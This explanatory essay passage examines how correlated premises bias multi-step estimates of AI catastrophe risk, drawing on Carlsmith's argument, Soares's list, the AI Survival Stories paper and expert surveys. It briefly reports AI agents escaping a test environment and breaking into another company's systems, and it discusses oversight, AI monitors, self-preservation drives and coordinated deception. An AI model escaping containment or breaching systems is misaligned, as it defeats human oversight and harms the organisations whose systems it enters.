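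To find out whether the forecaster has under-updated, someone has to ask her about the worldviews as well as the premises, because her probabilities for the premises can be consistent with one another even if she has under-updated. Suppose she gives the second premise 67.5% if the first is true and 48.75% if it is false. Weighted by how likely she thinks the first premise is, these average out to 60%, so they are consistent, and they could belong to someone who thinks the premises are less closely connected. She could also say how likely she thinks each worldview is, and what probability she would give each premise if she were sure of that worldview. If averaging the products within each worldview gives 27%, and multiplying her six conditional figures gives 12%, at least one set of answers is wrong.

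Another check is to ask how the halfway updater would react to news. In another essay, Carlsmith points out that someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. In general, the chance of ever reaching a higher figure can't be more than the current figure divided by the higher one. The halfway updater is at 12%, and she gives the first three premises a 29% chance of all coming true. Suppose she admits that seeing them come true would move her to 70%, the correct figure in the example. She then gives herself at least a 29% chance of reaching 70%, but the most that someone at 12% can consistently give is 17%. Either her figures for the later premises are too low, or she is wrong about how she would react.

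She could also estimate the same argument with fewer premises. If she grouped the six premises into three pairs, judged each pair correctly on its own and then updated halfway as before, her total would rise from 12% to 17%, because she would have fewer later figures to get wrong. Carlsmith's shorter version gave a slightly lower total than his longer one, but he had adjusted his figures to make the two agree. Researchers could run a cleaner test by giving the long version to some forecasters and the short version to others. If the long version consistently produced lower totals, that would suggest either under-updating or reluctance to give high probabilities. To tell these apart, researchers could include an argument with independent premises, where only the reluctance could lower the total.

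## When the same correlation makes the risk estimate too high

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires several things to happen. Many pessimists about AI instead list things that must all go right for humanity to survive, so that any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe. If the items on such a list tend to go right or wrong together, someone who ignores this will overestimate the risk.

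### Swapping the outcomes

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two worldviews are equally likely, but that humanity now survives only if six things go right. Each has a 90% chance of going right under the reassuring worldview and a 30% chance under the alarming one. The same arithmetic as before now gives the chance of survival, which is 4.7% if we ignore the worldviews and 26.6% if we account for them. Ignoring them therefore puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% when it should be 73%.

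The direction of the error depends on which outcome requires everything on the list, so rewording the argument does not reverse it. When Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, his risk estimate stayed at about 5%.

Ignoring the correlation makes the risk estimate too high when someone lists separate routes to catastrophe and treats them as independent. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.8³, or 51%, so the risk is 49%. Now suppose the alarming and reassuring worldviews are equally likely, and each route has a 40% chance under the alarming one and no chance under the reassuring one. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the risk is now 50% × (1 − 0.6³) = 39%. It is lower because the routes tend to lead to catastrophe in the same possible futures, and a second route adds little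 to the risk in a future where the first has already done so.

The risk is 20% if the three routes always occur together. It reaches 60% if no two can both occur, which is the only case where adding the three probabilities gives the right answer.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a list is conjunctive or disjunctive. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes measures for making an AI system's goals safe, but uses the label "AND/OR?" where they combine, because safety might require all of them or only some. With four measures that each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of safety would be 6% if all were necessary and 94% if one was enough. If the measures always worked or failed together, the chance would be 50% either way.

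### Soares's list

In a 2022 post, Soares put the chance of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that ruin is disjunctive and that survival requires many things to go right, in response to readers who thought he was predicting an unlikely chain of events.

His simplified model lists 16 of these things. Some concern the state of the world, such as a leading organisation having enough time to build a safe system. Others concern research, such as people noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the organisation that builds the system, which has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and avoid leaking its technology.

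Soares gives no probabilities for the items. If each had an independent 90% chance of being solved, humanity's chance of survival would be 19%, and at 80% each it would be 3%. He anticipates the objection and agrees that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. Solving one problem would be evidence that people could solve the others, so he thinks survival is more likely than the product suggests. He adds that listing more problems can't push his estimate of the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

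Soares's high estimate therefore depends more on his low opinion of that competence than on the length of the list. In the six-item example, a risk above 90% would require a credence below 19% in the reassuring worldview. As evidence for his view, Soares cites the United States government's response to COVID-19, which he says included a ban on private testing, and the small number of AI researchers working on the problems he considers lethal. One government's mistakes during a pandemic are limited evidence of how the whole world would handle a different emergency.

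His list may also make the risk estimate too high for reasons unrelated to correlation. He grants that some items can compensate for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. One commenter objected that he assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another pointed out that he omits the possibility of a serious warning followed by a huge effort to prevent disaster.

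Pessimists also use disjunctive arguments for individual premises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI that can do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any one of many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. But these advantages could all be insufficient for the same reason. If scientific progress depended mainly on slow physical experiments, neither faster thinking nor better mathematics would help as much.

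### Two dozen things that could go wrong

The writer Zack M. Davis explores the problem in a dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, who questions him. Doomimir argues that AI systems that behave well while they are weaker than humans may not do so once they are stronger. If two dozen things change between those two periods, he says, developers would have to handle every one correctly on the first try.

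Simplicia asks whether this is the kind of multiple-stage argument that pessimists criticise. If each of 24 solutions has a 95% chance of working, multiplying gives a 0.95²⁴ = 29% chance that they all work. To reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which is higher than most people would feel comfortable giving. She compares this to a sceptic's argument that nobody could build the picture-generating programs that now exist, because they would have to get hands, birds and pleasing colours right, and each is a separate problem.

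All of Simplicia's examples are affected by how well neural networks generalise from training cases to new ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they generalise so well that all 24 solutions are certain to work, and a 50% chance that each solution has only an independent 90% chance of working. Each solution then has a 95% chance of working overall, but the chance that they all work is 54%, almost twice the 29% we would get by multiplying the 24 individual chances.

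The comparison with pictures is limited, though, because developers could look at badly drawn hands and try again, while Doomimir worries that there would be no second attempt. Davis leaves the question open. Byrnes imagines developers who fixed each problem only after it appeared, but adds that developers who had prevented every problem in advance would deserve more confidence about the next one. Their record would be a reason to think that the solutions tend to succeed together.

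One forum writer describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an outcome into many mutually exclusive routes, overestimates each one slightly and adds them up. For example, ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the correct figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%. According to this writer, people rarely do the sum and instead just call the case for an outcome disjunctive, which makes the overestimates harder to notice. Not every disjunctive argument has this flaw, and the mistake can occur even when the routes have no common cause.

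### Four ways to survive

An argument can focus on survival and still make catastrophe depend on several premises all being true. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, *Philosophy of AI*, 2025) starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises is false.

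| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. | Recent progress and heavy investment suggest that AI will keep improving. |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. | Developers are in a race, and the whole world would have to agree. |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. | Competition for resources and human attempts at control create conflict. |
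| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity. | Safety must be nearly perfect, but it depends on fallible people and devices. |

The paper covers the next few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so its results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that debates about AI usually assume that humanity will survive and ask how likely catastrophe is, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start from destruction and ask what could save humanity. Their calculation still has the same form as Carlsmith's. Any one of their four stories is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail, and they multiply together the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have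 failed.

If each story has a 50% chance of success on that basis, the risk is 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. Someone who puts most of her hope in alignment might give the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the table, which makes the risk 21.6%.

They conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateau stories a combined 80% chance must give survival through alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%, because 20% × 25% = 5%. Whether that much confidence is unreasonable depends on how serious the difficulties in the table are.

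### Do the four stories fail together?

Cappelen and colleagues make each failure conditional on the earlier ones, yet they also claim that each story's difficulties are "structurally independent" of the others'. They later admit that the difficulties for alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible people and devices make both harder, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance may therefore not have thought enough about what the earlier failures imply for the later stories.

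The effect could be large. Suppose each story has an 80% chance of failing under the alarming worldview and a 20% chance under the reassuring one, with the worldviews again equally likely. Each story then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is 20.6%, more than three times the 6.25% it would be if the failures were independent. Ignoring the correlation makes this estimate too low, unlike an estimate based on Soares's list.

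*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives a specific reason why the failures would be connected. Some methods of oversight would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which works only if the monitoring systems are aligned. If such methods make up half the chance of successful oversight, that chance falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. A ban on powerful AI can also serve as a crude form of oversight. When Grossi divides the chance of successful oversight equally among three kinds of method and removes the two that have already failed, the total risk rises to 10.4%.

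If the original 50% already took the failure of alignment into account, this correction would count that failure twice. Grossi's argument works better against someone who chose 50% only for lack of a better number. He divides the chance equally because he has no information about how the methods compare, and he acknowledges that this principle is controversial.

Correlation matters even more when there are more safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded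 that many techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

### Missing stories and the reply to critics

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) argues that *AI Survival Stories* may overestimate the risk because its four stories don't cover every way of surviving. For instance, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another in check, even if they didn't share human goals and nobody could oversee them. He therefore treats the method as giving an upper bound on the risk. Since arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, Dung suggests using both methods. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

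In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons she might not, such as illness or a better invitation. If she stays at home, the reason will probably be on the list. The comparison makes their method look a bit more reliable than it is, because people have been to many parties but have never dealt with extremely powerful AI.

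Adding an "other stories" category leaves the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how many stories it contains and therefore what chance of success to give it. Grossi shows that giving the category a 50% chance halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.4%.

The result is an upper bound only if the four probabilities are also right. Someone who updates too little when the earlier stories fail, and so gives the later ones too high a probability, could underestimate the risk even if she has left out several ways of surviving.

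Correlation also matters in the fifth story. In a simple model, Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligent system to a world with many. If each system had a 50% chance of being aligned, humanity would survive in half of the worlds with one system. In a world with many, about half the systems would be aligned, and they could bargain with the others for a share of the resources. But this assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers trained all the systems in the same way, one flaw could misalign every one of them, and having many would offer little protection. Cappelen and colleagues mention other problems, including that the systems might fight instead of bargaining.

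### Early failures that prevent later ones

Premises can also be negatively dependent, meaning that if one is true, the next is less likely. This could arise if an early AI disaster served as a "warning shot" that led people to prevent a worse one, as Carlsmith hopes might happen before humanity is disempowered.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an early disaster. The chance that humans later lose control of AI is 20% if the disaster happens and 40% if it doesn't, which averages out to 30%. If an argument for catastrophe requires both events, multiplying 50% by 30% gives 15%, which is too high because it ignores the dependence between them. The correct answer is 50% × 20% = 10%. But if the argument doesn't require an early disaster, the chance that humans lose control is 30%, and two-thirds of that comes from cases with no early disaster to serve as a warning.

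Warnings have had an effect before. Like Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues mention nuclear accidents, and they add the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But they also note that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and that none of the successful precedents has lasted a thousand years. Small accidents are likely, but accidents large enough to persuade many people are less so. People may also blame an accident on human error or on a fault that developers can easily fix.

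Preventing an accident could even make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They want people to be ready to press for a ban if an accident occurs, but they don't recommend causing accidents or letting all of them happen.

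Others doubt that warnings would help much. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity might respond too weakly or make things worse, and compares this to humanity's handling of COVID-19. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings such as AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks, and finds it plausible that none would lead to an adequate response. *Preparing for a warning shot* says the response could be good or bad, and gives this as a reason to prepare for one.

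Possible warning shots have already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the incident would finally lead to AI safety regulation. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026). *Warning shots* argues that smaller incidents like the one at Hugging Face can build support for action by drawing attention to the problem. It is too early to tell whether these incidents will make later failures less likely.

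An early disaster would also make later failures more likely, because it would be evidence that AI is dangerous and that people are bad at controlling it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study in which sceptics about AI risk raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25% when they supposed that a series of warning shots had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion of damage. They apparently treated the disaster more as evidence of danger than as something that would prompt prevention, although their estimate remained very low.

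The response to a warning could increase the danger. Grossi imagines that a warning shot leads to a ban and a collapse in research funding, but that powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have to oversee it with outdated methods, so the failure of the ban would make oversight more likely to fail too.

Routes to catastrophe can also be negatively dependent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful AI could reduce some risks but increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. Sharing AI more widely could have the opposite effect. If two such routes each have a 20% chance and can never both occur, the total risk is 40%, but treating them as independent gives an underestimate of 36%.

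### Telling which way an estimate errs

The direction of the error depends on which outcome requires every item on the list, and on whether the truth of one item makes the others more or less likely. The table shows what happens when someone treats the items as independent.

| How the estimate works | Items make one another more likely | Items make one another less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires every premise to be true, as in Carlsmith's argument. | Risk too low | Risk too high |
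| Catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, as in *AI Survival Stories*. | Risk too low | Risk too high |
| Survival requires everything to go right, as in Soares's list. | Risk too high | Risk too low |
| Any one of several routes leads to catastrophe. | Risk too high | Risk too low |

If the dependence is mixed, the reader has to compare each figure with the correct conditional probability. The table also applies only to errors from ignoring dependence. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk estimate too high, and leaving out routes to catastrophe makes it too low, whether or not the items are correlated.

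Many arguments combine these forms, and correcting only part of the dependence can then turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Suppose either of two routes can lead to catastrophe, and each requires three premises. Every premise has a 90% chance of being true under the alarming worldview and a 30% chance under the reassuring one, and the two worldviews are equally likely. Treating all six premises as independent gives a risk of 38.5%, but the correct figure is 49%. Correcting for the dependence within each route while still treating the two routes as independent raises the estimate to 61%, which is further from the correct figure than 38.5% was.

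## Evidence that people's answers to the premises move together

People who give one premise about AI risk a high probability often do the same for others. Surveys can measure this correlation across people. It differs from dependence between premises, where the probability a person gives one premise changes if another is true. It also differs from shared error, where one mistaken background belief biases several of a person's estimates in the same direction.

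### What a survey can measure

In the earlier example, each of six premises had a 90% chance of being true under an alarming worldview and a 30% chance under a reassuring one. Suppose Anna is certain of the alarming worldview and Tom is certain of the reassuring one. Anna answers 90% six times and Tom answers 30% six times, so their answers move together perfectly. But each of them treats the premises as independent, because supposing that the first is true gives neither a reason to change the other five answers. Both can therefore multiply their six answers, and the totals of 53% and 0.07% follow from what they believe.

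Now suppose that a hundred people all give each worldview a 50% chance, and all answer 60% when asked about each premise on its own. A survey would find no correlation across these people, because they all give the same answers. Yet the premises are strongly dependent for each person, and multiplying the six answers would give 4.7% instead of the 26.6% that their views imply for all six premises together.

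Surveys can't detect shared error either. Anna and Tom can't both be right about the worldviews, so at least one of them is making a mistake that distorts all six answers, but we can't tell who from the answers. The hundred people who agree with one another could also be making the same mistake.

A correlation across people still matters to anyone who is unsure whom to believe. Someone who thinks Anna and Tom are equally likely to be right should put the total at 26.6%, the average of their totals. The premises are dependent for this person, because supposing any one of them true is a reason to trust Anna more.

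### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of a draft of Carlsmith's report to give their own probabilities for its premises. Their instructions, which appear at the top of Ben Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, describe the claims as imprecise and call for only rough figures. Some reviewers explained their figures at length, as Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) did in his *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The table shows figures from the ten published reviewers who answered more or less as asked, with Carlsmith's 2021 figures for comparison. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

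| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
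| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

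A reviewer's overall risk estimate need not equal the product of their answers to the premises. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he puts the risk at 65%. He was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

Kokotajlo and Lifland each give every premise at least as high a probability as Carlsmith does. Other reviewers are harder to classify as pessimists or optimists. Wallace thinks it unlikely that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but he is almost certain that some of the systems will do great damage if the first three premises are true. The software engineer is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, but gives the premise between them only 10%.

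Two more reviewers don't fit the table. Soares gave the first premise 85%, but merged the others into two larger steps and gave each 95%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped Alignment Difficulty, and put the first premise above 99% and Disempowerment far below 1%.

A forum writer calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers to each pair of premises, and found that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall exactly together, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. The writer converted the answers to log-odds, the logarithms of the odds (a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1). On that scale, moving from 90% to 99% is as big a change as moving from 50% to about 92%.

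The writer left out the computer scientist. Soares gave one 95% for Incentives and Alignment Difficulty together and another for the last three premises together, so the writer filled in his missing answers by splitting each figure equally. That gives about 97.5% for Incentives and for Alignment Difficulty, and about 98.3% for each of the last three premises. Repeating the calculation from the published figures, with Soares and the ten reviewers in the table, again gives 13 positive correlations out of 15. Wallace is left out of the bottom row only, because one of his answers is missing.

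| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | −0.08 | | | | |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.27 | 0.71 | | | |
| Power-Seeking | −0.19 | 0.76 | 0.46 | | |
| Disempowerment | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.53 | |
| Catastrophe | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of getting 13 or more positive ones would be only 0.4%. The forum writer who gives this figure tells readers to put almost no trust in it, partly because the correlations are not independent. The writer also wonders whether they would have included the table in the post if it had shown the opposite result.

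Soares's answers show why the lack of independence matters. They are above average on all six premises, so including them raises all 15 correlations. Without them, only 10 of the 15 are positive. The forum writer also partly invented his answers to five of the premises.

Thorstad has a large effect too, because 0.1% and 0.5% are extreme values on the log-odds scale. The correlation between Incentives and Alignment Difficulty is 0.71 with Soares and Thorstad included, but −0.20 without them. Without the two men, the correlation is still 0.68 between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and 0.61 between Incentives and Power-Seeking. The forum writer singled out these two pairs and suggested that general beliefs about sudden change and about the power of incentives connect them. But with nine people, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard,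 and with 15 pairs, one could easily reach that by chance.

Reviewers' answers to the first premise, on whether APS systems will be possible, have little to do with their answers to the next four. Reviewers who expect APS systems to arrive late are not consistently less worried about what would happen if they arrived. If the reviewers' answers reflect two worldviews, those worldviews probably don't differ much on the first premise, which limits how far multiplying the premises' probabilities can understate the chance that all of them are true.

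The correlation also affects the estimate of a reader who can't decide between the reviewers. Nine of them answered all six premises. If she thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right, she should multiply each reviewer's answers together and average the nine products, which gives 11.2%. If she instead averages the answers to each premise and then multiplies the averages, she gets 5.6%. This second method gives Thorstad's answer on Disempowerment as much weight as Kokotajlo's, even though the reader is by then assuming several claims that Thorstad thought very unlikely. The difference between the two results depends heavily on who took part, since Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three-quarters of the 11.2%.

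Open Philanthropy did not choose its reviewers at random. A group that includes well-known pessimists and firm sceptics tends to show stronger correlations than a group of people with moderate views.

### What two reviewers wrote

The written reviews help show how one belief can affect several answers. Aschenbrenner's figures for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking are identical to Carlsmith's, but his figure for Disempowerment is half of Carlsmith's because he thinks people, companies and countries usually keep one another in check. He gives Amazon and China as examples of powerful agents with their own aims that others manage to contain. He expects the same to happen with AI, since a dangerous system would appear in a world already full of other AI systems that people could use against it, and governments could cut off its supply of chips.

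He also gives Catastrophe only 50%, because he expects any uncorrected systems to be only subtly misaligned. His belief in competition may lower this answer too, since competition would presumably catch the worst systems first. If so, a single view about how societies work lowers two of his answers, which together reduce his total to about a quarter of what it would be with Carlsmith's figures in their place.

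Carlsmith replied in the margins that AI systems could hold one another in check while humans lost power to all of them. Humans compete with one another too, but this has not given chimpanzees any control over their future. Aschenbrenner said his estimate could change substantially if research showed how likely AI systems are to deceive people in a coordinated way for years, or to improve very suddenly.

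Garfinkel was least convinced that systems with very different goals will tend to seek power, a claim Thorstad also disputes. He gave lower probabilities than Carlsmith for both premises that rely on it, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. He also found it hard to put a probability on the report's central claim, because he could not picture a world in which AI had disempowered humanity. Someone in that position may fall back on a general feeling of optimism or pessimism, although Garfinkel doesn't say that he did.

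### The superforecasters

In 2023, Carlsmith published answers that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave to the same premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another's reasoning and revised their figures. The table compares their final median answers with Carlsmith's.

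| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But given those three, their medians imply only a 0.5% chance that the other three are true, compared with his 25%.

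Confidence that societies respond well to danger fits this pattern better than general optimism about AI, which should have lowered the superforecasters' early answers too. Such confidence would lower their answers on Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, but not on whether anyone can build APS systems or wants to. It wouldn't explain the 40% for Catastrophe, though, since by that stage society's response has already failed. Carlsmith regards Catastrophe as largely a question of ethics, so the superforecasters may have differed from him on it for an unrelated reason.

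The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together. They could have produced this gap without any of them making a mistake, because medians don't multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose two people each give one premise 90% and another 20%, but disagree about which is which, and a third person gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. So the gap alone doesn't show that the superforecasters under-updated on the separate premises and did better on the overall question.

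Good Judgment also asked a shorter version of the question. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, which is higher than their answer for the six premises. Splitting the argument into more steps may have lowered the six-premise total, but the shorter version also allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe.

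Medians can't show whether each superforecaster's answers to the different premises moved together. If they did, the group discussion could have contributed, since a persuasive member might have changed several of another member's answers at once.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field (2025) surveyed a larger group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field had based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

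Field then drew a network that connected two answers if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 in strength. Two clusters stood out:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

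People who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. Field concludes that there are two distinct worldviews among AI experts.

The correlations could be quite weak. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field included only five of the nine statements in the network, choosing those with the strongest correlations. Respondents' views on whether some AI systems might have a welfare worth caring about had very little to do with their other answers.

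Two of the five statements are about the conclusion rather than the reasons for it. Someone who thinks people overstate catastrophic risks will be less inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them, whatever she thinks about goals or off switches. A correlation between these two answers is therefore weak evidence that people's answers to separate premises move together.

A correlation between statements does not mean that people fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly between the two extremes. Many respondents also agreed with statements from both clusters. Since 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have said both.

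Only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Their answers were far from everyone else's. They gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 2.9 among academics and 2.7 in industry. A small group that differs from the rest on many statements can create correlations across the whole sample, as Soares did among Carlsmith's reviewers.

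Halfway through the survey, respondents read one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI, and then rated the statements again. Their answers barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but a few minutes of reading might not change people's minds even if their beliefs about AI were unconnected.

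The survey's answers are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's premises, because respondents said whether they agreed with statements, while the premises call for conditional probabilities. A respondent might agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI system. We can't infer from this how likely she would think Disempowerment is, supposing that some systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage before anyone stopped them.

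### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give for their views instead of asking for ratings. Their material, since extended, comes from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They had two AI models each summarise what a guest said about AI risk and break it into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one.

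The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different person. The models judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs really disagreed, and looked for the premises on which they disagreed. The models also judged whether each of these disagreements was a "root" disagreement or would disappear if the two people settled another one.

One comparison was between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks by adding safeguards as AI gradually improves, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence forever. The models identified seven disagreements between them and attributed most of these to whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, including a dispute about whether better systems are easier or harder to control. The other two underlying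 questions were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to disasters that allow no second chance.

Most pairs did not reduce to a single disagreement. Across the 7,477 pairs in which the models located a clash, they found 19,499 clashes and classified 12,761 as roots, meaning clashes that did not depend on another one. That is an average of 2.6 clashes per pair, of which 1.7 were roots. About a third of the clashes did depend on another one, which suggests some connection between premises, but much less than if one belief drove every disagreement.

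However, the models may have missed deeper connections because they examined the arguments one pair at a time. A general belief such as trust in institutions might affect several of a person's premises without appearing in any argument. The human check also covered only the first part of the process. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't assess which clashes depended on which.

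Koçak and colleagues found that root disagreements about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of the premises. Values and present or past facts made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises. Koçak and colleagues report that in a separate project, where opposing experts worked together for months, the disagreement also came mainly from differences over causes and forecasts.

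An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* made the bolder claim that the dispute over existential risk arises fundamentally from different beliefs about "design vs. emergence in complex systems". People who hold the design view think AI's makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while people who hold the emergence view think its abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. A belief this general could affect someone's answers to nearly all of Carlsmith's premises.

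The evidence for that claim is weaker than the counts of clashes. The models grouped the causal arguments into 70 types. The researchers then matched the two sides' types by hand and chose design versus emergence as a summary, and in the revised version they describe this step as their own reading of the material. Some common arguments fit that summary poorly. For example, ten guests argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which is closer to doubting Carlsmith's first premise than to trusting in design.

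People can also draw opposite conclusions from emergence. The podcast study associates it with pessimism, but Garfinkel wrote in his review that he would feel more optimistic if power-seeking emerged from large networks of AI systems than if individual systems tended toward it, because he thought keeping people involved in the network's decisions would then be a more promising way to avoid disaster.

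## Whether aligned answers reveal a worldview disagreement

Two people may differ in the same direction on most of an argument's premises because they hold different worldviews, but other things can also produce this pattern. If their worldviews do differ, settling one premise at a time may not bring their overall estimates much closer. Some writers on AI also use "worldview" to mean more than a set of general beliefs.

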